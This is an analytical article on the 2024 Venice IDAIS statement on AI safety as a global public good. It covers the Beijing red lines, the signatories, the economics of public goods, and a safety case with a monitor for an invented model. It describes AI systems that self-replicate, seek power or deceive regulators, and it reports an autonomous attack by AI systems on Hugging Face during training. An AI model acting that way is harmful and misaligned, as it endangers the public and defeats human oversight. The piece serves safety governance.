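# The 2024 Venice consensus statement on AI safety as a global public good

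## The Venice meeting, its signatories and the red lines agreed in Beijing

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* is a short policy document signed in Venice in September 2024 by mainly Chinese and Western scientists, along with some former officials. The signatories warn that loss of human control over advanced AI systems, or malicious use of them, could be catastrophic for everyone. They want states to agree on emergency measures and set up institutions to run them, require developers to show that their systems are safe, and fund independent research on safety and on ways to check safety claims. The statement is not binding, and it matters mostly because of who agreed to it while the United States and China were competing hard over the same technology, and because it addresses a problem that many of the same people had left open in Beijing six months earlier.

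### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting and the one in Venice: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, hosts the meetings. In 2024 it was a project of FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs.

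Diplomats call this kind of meeting a Track II dialogue. Official talks are Track I. In a Track II dialogue, participants may know officials well, but they discuss an international problem in a personal capacity, as Guest, Aird and Heide explain in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023). Since Heide co-wrote it, this guide for organisers is also a fair indication of what IDAIS was meant to achieve. Guest, Aird and Heide argue that if American and Chinese experts publicly announce together that they are worried, each side has less reason to skip safety measures on the assumption that the other will skip them too.

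A Track II dialogue cannot bind anyone. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in a separate US–China dialogue on AI and national security, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such meetings explore ideas, not policies, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Officials can take up some of the ideas or none. This deniability makes the meetings possible, but it also makes a signed text weak evidence of what any government will do.

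Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, name two risks of track II dialogues that might worry policymakers. Participants could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or could reveal how capable their own country's systems are. Guest and Williams list red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do, among the topics that carry little of either risk, presumably because people can agree on them without describing their own systems' capabilities.

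Admirers of IDAIS compare it with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other treaties. Pugwash also had problems that are relevant to the comparison. Guest and colleagues note that some groups avoided it as too friendly to communism and others as too hostile, and that it lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards the communist side.

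People who attend meetings like the one in Venice may overestimate what governments will accept. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* offers a little evidence of this from 2026. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people from Track II and AI safety work, to rate twelve topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue, while the Track II group was more optimistic about nearly all of them. The sample is small and drawn from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, but the gap is a reason not to take the optimism of a Track II text at face value.

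### From Ditchley Park to Beijing

The first IDAIS meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. (Gardels wrongly places the IDAIS meeting at Bletchley Park.) CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the resulting statement with its 19 signatures in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories already called AI safety a global public good. They recommended that governments register powerful models, track AI incidents and require independent audits. They did not specify any red lines themselves, but they wanted governments to define "clear red lines" and ensure that any system that crossed one would be shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

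That came at the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, which the Safe AI Forum held in Beijing with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute. Twenty-four people signed the result, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines, each under its own heading:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system may be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability.
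- **Power seeking.** No system may "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system may "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", and none may violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system may have the ability to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that lead to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
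- **Deception.** No system may be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The signatories describe the list as non-exhaustive. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a regulator would have to find out what a system could do, including things it has never done. The line on power seeking instead forbids an action, which a regulator might see only after it has happened. The qualifiers "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" also require judgement. For example, the scientists did not specify how much power is undue, so someone else would have to decide. The first line still allows a system to improve itself with explicit human approval and help.

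The larger gap was enforcement. The Beijing signatories proposed what they called a roadmap, in which states would register the largest models and training runs, adopt matching rules, and make access to world markets depend on an international audit of those rules. But they named no auditor, set no threshold for registration, and said nothing specific about what should happen if a system crossed a line. They also wrote that, before there was a meaningful risk of a crossing, scientists should develop tests to make each line measurable, which implies that the tests did not yet exist.

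### Three days in Venice

The third meeting focused on mechanisms for enforcing the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, which dates the meeting to 6 to 8 September 2024. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, on the dialogues' own website, gives 5 to 8 September, as does a New York Times report that Portside's *Sunday Science* reprinted. FAR.AI and IDAIS both say the meeting lasted three days, which fits the shorter range better.

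The participants met at the Casa dei Tre Oci, which belongs to the billionaire philanthropist Nicolas Berggruen. His think tank, the Berggruen Institute, partnered with the Safe AI Forum on the event. Geoffrey Hinton, a third Turing Award winner, took part remotely. The first day's sessions covered early-warning thresholds (capability levels at which a model may be close to a red line), the AI safety institutes that several governments had recently set up, verification, and international governance. The statement came out of these discussions, and the scientists and organisers had drafted most of it before a group of policymakers and other experts joined on the second day. The scientists then presented it to the group, which included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

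The signatories say that nobody yet has the science to control AI systems that match or surpass human intelligence, and that such systems may arrive within decades or very soon. They want each state first to develop a national authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory, and these authorities to draw up a global contingency plan together. Later, states should build an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who took part, explained the urgency of the first step to the New York Times by asking, if someone found models beginning to improve themselves, "who are you going to call?" The three proposals are emergency agreements between the national authorities, a safety assurance framework for developers, and independent research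 on safety and verification, and they mostly serve this first step. Press summaries such as Fortune's (2024) blurred the timing a little by placing a new international body in the long term. The signatories do leave the power to prevent dangerous models for the long term, but they want a more modest body that brings the national authorities together as an *initial* mechanism.

Two versions of the statement exist. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy from the IDAIS site, and Gardels published another in Noema, the magazine he edits. Gardels also co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, so his account comes from the host's side. He presents the three recommendations as complete, but their wording differs in places from the IDAIS version. The Noema version has a different standard for a safety case (the argument a developer would submit to show that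 a system is safe) and a firmer funding target, a third of AI research and development rather than "a significant fraction". It also lacks the passage with the two time horizons. Neither Gardels nor AGORA explains the differences. AGORA treats the IDAIS site as the official source, which is a reason to prefer the IDAIS wording where the two conflict.

### Who signed, and for whom

Copies of the signatory list also differ. One IDAIS copy has 31 names, while another copy adds Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for a total of 33. Zhang's absence from the shorter list looks like a mistake, because he was one of the meeting's conveners and appears in the group photograph from Venice. Song's omission cannot be checked this way. The table uses the longer list.

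| Main role | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Universities outside China | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Robert Trager, Dawn Song, Chen Xin | 7 |
| Chinese universities and research institutes | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, He Tianxing, Yang Yaodong, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao, Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan | 10 |
| AI companies | Tang Jie (Zhipu AI), Sam Bowman (Anthropic) | 2 |
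| Singapore's public bodies | Ong Chen Hui, Kwok-Yan Lam | 2 |
| Former holders of public office | Mary Robinson, Fu Ying, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 3 |
| Organisers and host | Fynn Heide, Conor McGurk, Saad Siddiqui, Isabella Duan, Adam Gleave, Dawn Nakagawa | 6 |
| Others | Sebastian Hallensleben, Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme | 3 |

Scientists and other academics make up about half of the signatories and give the list most of its authority. Six of the 33 signatories ran or hosted the event: four from the Safe AI Forum, the head of FAR.AI and the president of the Berggruen Institute. Excluding them leaves 27, which is a better measure of support. Twelve of the 33 come from China, counting Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister for whom IDAIS gives no current post. The rest come from North America, Europe and Singapore. Guest and colleagues had recommended such a mix, arguing that people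 from third countries make a meeting look less like a contest between the United States and China.

Only the two signatories from Singapore currently work in or close to a government's AI administration. Ong is an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the sector there, and Lam directs Singapore's AI safety institute, which sits within a university. No one from any other national government, including those of the United States, China and Britain, or from the European Commission signed. Among the European signatories, Hallensleben comes closest to such a role, as chair of the committee that writes Europe's technical standards for AI.

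Most of the companies that the Venice proposals would bind had no one among the signatories. Tang is chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, but he is also a Tsinghua professor. Bowman also held a university post, at New York University, and IDAIS lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, not as an executive. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek are all missing from the list. Company support was somewhat stronger in Beijing, where the signatories included Zhipu's chief executive and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

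The Chinese signatures are better evidence of official views than the Western ones, but still weak evidence. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government on average, and warn that this may limit what those participants can say. They describe BAAI, whose director and founding chairman both signed in Venice, as a quasi-governmental organisation with central and municipal funding. It seems very unlikely that the two would have signed a text Beijing found objectionable. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) is a copy of the organisers' announcement on the website of Zhang's institute, so a major Chinese university was also willing to publicise the call. All this suggests that the authorities tolerated the statement, but not that they agreed with it. Stronger claims of official support come from people with a stake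 in IDAIS. The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines. Zhang says in FAR.AI's announcement that many governments, including China's, have drawn on IDAIS statements when writing policy, but he gives no example.

The Western signatures are not even evidence that governments tolerated the statement, because a Berkeley professor needs no one's permission to sign. Robinson and Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had both left office. A government and its country's AI developers had already diverged a few months earlier, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. China did not join the statement that other governments issued, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' safety pledges (Siddiqui et al., *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025).

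## What it means to call AI safety a global public good

The Venice signatories base their case for cooperation on the claim that, because the risks are global, it is "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". In economics, a public good is *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and *non-excludable*, meaning that nobody can stop others from enjoying it, even those who paid nothing. It is global if people in all countries benefit. Goods that lack one or both of these properties have other names. The examples in the table come from Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues' *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a report by sixteen researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Concordia AI (a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety) and other institutions.

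| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate |

"AI safety" could mean at least three things here: a low risk of catastrophe, knowledge of how to make AI systems safe, or the institutions that states would share.

A low risk of catastrophe fits the definition well. If no AI system ever helps anyone start a pandemic, people in Peru and California are both safer, whether or not Peru contributed, and the Peruvians' safety takes nothing away from the Californians. But the definition only fits the prevention of harms that would spread between countries. Preventing a chatbot from giving bad medical advice in one country is at most a national public good.

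Safety knowledge is only partly a public good. It is non-rival because two developers can use the same technique at once, but a developer can also keep a technique secret, which makes it a club good while it stays secret. Blomquist and colleagues expect such knowledge to influence the whole field eventually, because AI researchers have usually published their work openly. Even a secret technique has a public benefit, since a developer that uses it to avoid a disaster also protects its rivals from that disaster.

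Shared institutions fit the definition of a public good least well. Members of an international body can refuse to admit a state or to send it their incident reports, and the few experts able to staff such a body cannot work for every state at the same time. The Venice signatories also suggest making access to markets conditional on compliance, which works only because states can shut others out. This power to exclude is useful because a state cannot free-ride on a benefit that others can withhold.

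Blomquist and colleagues think the Venice statement treats safety protocols and verification methods as the public good. The text fits the first meaning better, since the signatories infer that AI safety is a global public good from the global nature of the risks. If the good is a low risk of catastrophe, and techniques and institutions are tools for achieving it, a government can accept the Venice claim and still keep some techniques to itself.

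### Why states might do too little

The signatories do not spell out how they get from a public good to cooperation between states, but the usual argument goes like this:

1. A severe AI accident or misuse in one country could harm people in all the others.
2. A measure that makes such an event less likely therefore protects everyone, including those who did not pay for it.
3. Whoever takes the measure bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, and so will tend to do less than would be best for everyone together.
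4. So states should cooperate, and share the costs.

Suppose a measure costs 10 and would give each of five states a benefit of 4. The total benefit is 20, twice the cost, but a state that paid alone would lose 6, so no state pays. If they split the cost, each pays 2 and receives a benefit of 4.

The third step can fail, however. If one of the five would gain 12 instead of 4, it would pay the full 10 itself and still come out 2 ahead, and the others would benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be in this position with AI, which is plausible. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a UN panel's figures in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China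 divide* (2026). Each has an enormous amount to lose from a catastrophe, so it is unclear why either would need an agreement.

One reason is that the large state considers only its own gain, so it would not pay for a measure costing 15 even though the five states together would gain 28. The other reason is rivalry. Suppose that taking a measure alone would also set the large state back by 5 against a competitor. If this brings its total loss to 15, more than the 12 it would gain, it does nothing. If the competitor agreed to take the same measure, the extra loss of 5 would disappear and both could go ahead. Blomquist and colleagues describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. For the United States and China, this rivalry is probably a better argument for cooperation than free-riding, but cooperation also requires each side to believe that the other is keeping its word.

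Not every safety measure needs a treaty. Blomquist and colleagues point out that negotiating an international agreement may waste time if a single company can carry out the measure effectively.

### Whose effort matters most

The value of a contribution depends on how contributions combine. With a *summation* good, only the total counts. Avoiding a tonne of carbon emissions, for example, helps the climate equally wherever it happens. The level of a *weakest-link* good depends on whoever does least. Disease surveillance is roughly like this, since an outbreak that one country misses can spread to the rest. With a *best-shot* good, the most successful effort serves everyone. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of a breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

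Avoiding an AI catastrophe is close to a weakest-link good. If three developers avoid causing one with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90, and their risks are independent, the chance that all three avoid it is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.88. Raising the weakest developer to 0.99 increases this to about 0.97. Raising one of the strongest to 0.999, which cuts its own risk by nine tenths, increases it only to about 0.89. Even if both of the stronger developers became perfectly safe, the chance would be only 0.90, because the third developer's risk would remain.

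A careful developer therefore has a selfish reason to help a careless one, even a competitor. Safety research is more of a best-shot good, since one team's discovery can serve everyone. But the discovery does little for the world until the least careful developer uses it.

It can also be hard to know who the weakest link is. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to estimates in Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). People can remove the safeguards on open-weight models. In a year's time, the weakest link might be someone with a downloaded model who is unknown to any safety authority.

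### Three objections from sympathetic critics

Blomquist and colleagues raise three main problems with the idea. They are not hostile to it. One of them, the Oxford social scientist Robert Trager, had signed the Venice statement six months earlier. (The report comes with a note that its authors do not all agree with every point, so nobody should pin a particular objection on Trager.)

They worry that the phrase dilutes responsibility. People now often hold the leading developers and states responsible for AI safety, and those developers and states may feel less pressure if it becomes everyone's job. But the definition of a public good concerns who benefits and leaves open who should pay. Clean air is a public good, and governments can still make factories buy the filters. The Venice signatories similarly insist that frontier developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their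 systems will not cross red lines. It is harder to answer the related worry that companies have less reason to make safety advances if they have to share them but pay for them alone. Public money would help, and the signatories ask for it.

The overlap between safety and capabilities is a more serious problem. Better tools for understanding a model's internal workings can help people oversee it, but they can also help engineers build a more powerful one. Governments may then refuse to share safety research for fear of helping a rival, and companies may pass off ordinary product improvements as safety work. Blomquist and colleagues reply that testing protocols, incident response procedures, shutdown mechanisms and access controls are fairly easy to separate from capabilities. They consider two areas harder to separate: alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people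 intend, and work on supervising very capable systems. Trusted intermediaries might pass on some of the more sensitive results.

This reply is sensible, and a low risk of catastrophe is still a public good. But the reply leaves states with fewer ways to work together to reduce that risk. The Venice signatories want "deep and foundational research" to guarantee the safety of advanced AI, and much of that is likely to be alignment research, which states would be least willing to share.

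The remaining objection is about fairness. A few countries build the most advanced AI, but everyone would suffer from a catastrophe, and poorer countries may see safety rules as an obstacle to their development. Many of them felt the same about limits on emissions, so the UN climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The Venice proposals are similar in that the strictest requirements would apply only to models above certain capability thresholds, which hardly anyone in a poor country is building.

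That deals with the direct costs, but it doesn't help a country that gets slower or more expensive access to AI because of rules it had no part in writing. No one from Africa, Latin America or South Asia signed in Venice, and the statement contains nothing about economic development. The disagreement persisted in 2026. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

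### The history of the phrase

IDAIS used the English phrase from the beginning. The Ditchley statement of October 2023, in the copy that CHAI published, calls AI safety "a global public good that should be supported by public and private investment". The Chinese version on the same page has 共同利益, or "common interest", which is much vaguer because countries can have a common interest in almost anything. The official Chinese translation of the Venice statement, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), has 全球公共产品, which uses the economists' term for a public good. This may only reflect a different translator's choice, but it makes an economic claim that was missing from the first Chinese text.

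A Chinese report called *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* came out shortly before the Venice statement, in July 2024, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's main AI event. According to Blomquist and colleagues, it came from government and academic institutions and treated the *ability to govern AI* as the public good, since countries can learn from each other's policies without using them up. Safety was one of its concerns, along with reliability and fairness. Two of Blomquist's co-authors, Kai Jia and Jing Zhao, seem to have worked on the Shanghai report too.

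On 22 September 2024, two weeks after the Venice meeting, Bengio signed the Manhattan Declaration, which makes a much broader claim. According to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, 21 researchers and policy experts signed it after a meeting at the United Nations. Koi Tū Centre for Informed Futures' *AI experts put forward the Manhattan Declaration* lists "Fostering AI as a global public good" as one of the declaration's ten principles. This treats AI itself as the public good. Gardels does the same in describing the Venice consensus as common ground for "regulating AI as a global public good", although the Venice signatories applied the term to AI safety, not to AI itself.

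Bengio returned to the broader claim in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (December 2025). It covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI systems. Bengio argues that societies will flourish only if they recognise that these risks are global and manage transformative AI as a global public good.

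Today's AI is not a global public good. Companies charge for access to their best models and keep the weights secret, and two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. Bengio presumably knows this and means that AI should serve everyone instead of being left to markets and national rivalry. That may be right, but the Venice argument does not support it. A low risk of catastrophe is non-excludable by nature, which is why states may underpay for it, whereas someone would have to make advanced AI non-excludable. Doing so by releasing every model openly would add many weak links.

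### Safety cooperation and competition over capabilities

The Venice signatories want governments to treat safety as a "cooperative area" for research and technical work, separate from their competition over capabilities. The Chinese version is slightly stronger, since it describes a field *independent of* (独立于) that competition. Both versions assume that states can cooperate on safety without first settling their wider rivalry.

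The best evidence in favour comes from Singapore, whose government brought researchers together in 2025 and 2026 to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Euronews (2025) reported that the first meeting drew OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with leaders from 11 countries, including the United States and China. That meeting produced the first Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second, which came out in July 2026. Six of the 14 members of its steering committee had signed the Venice statement: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Song and Xue Lan. The second consensus also involved far more companies than the Venice statement did, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as well as the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

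Casper and Mindermann justify the project in terms similar to the Venice statement's. They call for sharing information "for the global public good" and argue, citing Blomquist and colleagues, that rivals have "areas of mutual interest", such as risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification mechanisms. They note that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share information about aviation safety.

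Still, agreeing on what to study is a fairly easy test. The contributors took part as individuals, left policy outside the scope of the document, and made an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes contributed, but no one from a US government body is listed. Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, part of the problem is that developers lack strong enough reasons to use those methods, and a shared research agenda doesn't address that.

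The United States and China differ in how they separate safety from other AI issues. Tanner and colleagues describe two rival groupings. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and other AI inputs, which had 24 signatories by June 2026. China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries, none of them Western, had signed its founding agreement by July. At the Shanghai conference that month, China's state planning agency also released an action plan for AI cooperation that lists "security governance" as one of eight areas, along with computing and open ecosystems. (Chinese uses the same word, 安全, for safety and security.) China is therefore offering cooperation on safety as part of a package that also covers technology and development. The American delegate to the UN dialogue emphasised adoption and economic growth.

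The Venice signatories wanted to separate safety from competition over capabilities, but they did not account for competition over who runs the institutions, which is now well under way. Participants in a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought that distrust between the United States and China was holding back cooperation, and that the two might adopt different standards for AI agents. They were more hopeful about cooperation on particular issues, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. The former American officials in Kimmel's survey were also cautious about cooperation. A few narrow agreements seem much more likely than both governments treating all of AI safety as neutral ground.

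### Whether governments drew on IDAIS

In September 2024, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in making policy. Only two earlier statements existed at the time. China's Global Initiative for AI Governance almost certainly drew on neither, since Xi Jinping announced it at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, according to People's Daily's *2024 World AI Conference* (2024), and CHAI published the Ditchley statement on 31 October. The Shanghai report of July 2024 is more likely to have been influenced, because it shares a phrase with the Ditchley statement. But the phrase means something different in the report, and it is common in economics textbooks, so it may not have come from Ditchley.

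The scientists had access to senior Chinese officials. They presented the Beijing red lines to them in March 2024 and a new statement on AI deception in Shanghai in July 2025, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own account. It is unclear whether the officials then did anything differently. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise did see foreign influence on Chinese AI law, but they traced its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk to the international AI safety reports rather than to IDAIS. Bengio chairs those reports, which 29 governments back, so Zhang may be right that scientists in this circle influenced Chinese policy, though through a different document than he credits.

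A later Chinese-hosted project shows a similar pattern. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, released a report on AI safety and governance. China Daily (2025) reported that Zeng Yi, who signed the Venice statement, co-led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Blomquist's co-authors. But according to the World Internet Conference (2025), the report's main proposal is a global safety framework centred on the United Nations, which the Venice statement never mentions.

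Singapore is a stronger case than China. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, where the Venice signatory Ong Chen Hui works, supplied most of the secretariat for the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Singapore's government was acting on much the same idea, with many of the same people, although the Singapore Consensus came after Zhang spoke and is a research agenda rather than a regulation.

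## The safety assurance framework: how developers would show that red lines are not crossed

The safety assurance framework is the Venice proposal that would affect AI developers most directly. In Beijing the scientists had already made developers responsible for showing that their systems would not cross the red lines. In Venice they added a procedure for testing every frontier model, demanding much stronger evidence for any that comes near a red line, and monitoring models after release. They were firmer about some parts than others. Developers "must" demonstrate safety to national authorities and states "should" mandate testing and independent audits, but states only "could" require experts to approve a model before it goes further.

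### One model's path through the framework

The signatories give no worked example, so this one is invented. Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron and needs to show that it does not cross the red line on cyberattacks. The first step is to define "serious" damage in that red line, which the signatories leave to further scientific consensus. Suppose governments set the threshold at $10 million of damage from an attack carried out with no human help after the first instruction.

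Nobody can test this by having Heron attack a real bank, so regulators need an early-warning threshold at a lower level of capability. They might choose the ability to break into a realistic copy of a company's network in a fifth of attempts. The threshold has to be low enough to allow for progress between tests and for abilities that testers fail to bring out.

Below the threshold, Heron needs only limited testing. Early versions succeed in 3% of attempts, so training continues. Halfway through training the success rate reaches 30%, so the developer has to write a safety case for Heron's intended use. Independent auditors check the developer's claims before release. They might rerun the break-in tests and ask engineers whether anyone left out bad results.

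The signatories require a safety case before a developer deploys a model, but say only that states could also require approval before further training. A model can do damage before release, however. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems that arose well before the final version of a model existed. Testing only the final version could not have caught it. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and was seeking a larger role inside AI companies, so it stood to gain from the argument, but the example is still good. For Heron, the optional check halfway through training might be the most important one.

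After release, the developer keeps assessing Heron's behaviour automatically and reports when customers build it into critical systems. The signatories expect AI systems to interact with each other in ways that tests cannot predict. They also want run-time checks that the assumptions of the safety case still hold. If Heron's case assumes that it has no access to outside networks, and a customer connects it to a power company's control system, the check should fail and Heron should shut down. The shutdown has to be safe, because stopping halfway through a change to the control system could cause a blackout.

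The signatories also suggest giving individual engineers a duty to protect the public interest, like that of doctors and lawyers. An engineer who saw that Heron's safety case left out forty failed tests would have to object, even if the employer wanted to keep quiet. But AI engineers have no licence they could lose for breaching the duty, as doctors and lawyers do. The signatories do not say who would enforce it or whom the engineer should tell.

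Finally, states should work towards "mutual recognition and commensurability" of their frameworks. With mutual recognition, Japan could accept a safety case that British authorities had approved, so the developer would not need a new one for every market. But developers might take their models to the most lenient country first, so states need a way to compare standards before recognising each other's approvals.

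There has been a little progress on this. The World AI Conference in Shanghai released an action plan in July 2025 that includes shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found no clear body or mechanism to carry it out. In February 2026 the international network of government AI safety institutes published areas of consensus on automated evaluations, cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). It is still much easier for countries to agree on how to run a test than to accept each other's conclusions about safety. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's security studies centre, Dong wants Chinese, American and other scientists to work out together what evidence a developer should provide before deployment. Dong also warns that verification cannot remove all the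 politics from the technology, mentioning where red lines are placed and where test data comes from.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Heron's might look like this:

- **Claim.** Heron, used through the developer's own servers, will not carry out a cyberattack that causes $10 million of damage.
- **Argument.** Heron refuses nearly all requests to attack, and a separate monitor stops nearly all the attacks that it does begin.
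- **Evidence.** In tests, Heron refused 99 of every 100 such requests, and the monitor caught 99 of every 100 attacks that got through.

If the two safeguards fail independently, an attempted attack succeeds with probability 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. If the same disguise fools both, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. The argument therefore also needs evidence that attacks that get past the first safeguard don't usually get past the second. The main advantage of a safety case over a list of test results is that an auditor can see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

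The example also exposes a problem with the red line. The Beijing signatories wrote that no system should be *able* to carry out such an attack, but Heron may well be able to without its safeguards. The claim is compatible with the red line only if "system" means the model together with its safeguards. That reading is reasonable while the model stays on the developer's servers, but not if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

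The two published versions of the Venice statement define a safety case differently. The IDAIS version defines it as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe. In the Noema version, which Gardels published, the developer shows that the design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". The IDAIS wording requires numbers and specifies that the analysis must convince scientists, but AI scientists disagree widely about catastrophic risk, and it is unclear how many would have to agree. The Noema wording refers directly to the probability of harm, which is the quantity that matters, and would let a developer rely more on explanation. Neither version specifies how low the probability must be.

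Both are stricter than what the scientists had asked for in Beijing six months earlier, when evaluations alone would have been enough. The IDAIS statement from that meeting would have let developers make their case with "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

### Why passing tests is not enough

The Venice signatories say that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Some simple statistics support them. Suppose that Heron's developer wants to confirm by testing the whole system that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempted attacks succeed. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs enough clean trials that a system with exactly that failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time:

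0.9999ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 trials with no failures. The number of trials needed is roughly 3/*p*, so showing a rate below 1 in a million would take about 3 million. Allowing Heron one failure would raise the number needed for the original target to about 47,000.

A frontier developer could afford 30,000 trials, which would cost $3 million at $100 per simulated attack. Making the trials independent and realistic is harder. Developers would learn little about a sixth trick from 30,000 variations on the same five. Real attackers also don't pick their methods at random. They search for one that works and then use it repeatedly. Even a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about ten successful attacks per 100,000 attempts, which may be far too many if each does $10 million of damage.

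### Whether anyone could write such a case

Testing can quantify a well-defined failure, but there is no accepted method for calculating the overall probability that an advanced AI system will cause a catastrophe. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps will fail because they understand pumps and have decades of records. Frontier models, by contrast, change every few months, and nobody fully understands how they work. AI risk modeling still had unsolved problems in September 2026, when a workshop on its technical foundations led to the paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

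Defenders of the framework can reply that showing Heron is safe is the developer's responsibility, and that Heron should stay unreleased if nobody can make a convincing case. This position is consistent, but it comes close to banning models above the threshold until the science improves. The signatories had left the power to prevent dangerous models for the longer term, and a strict reading of the IDAIS definition would introduce much of that power sooner. The Noema definition seems more workable in the near term, though it gives developers more room to explain away a weak result.

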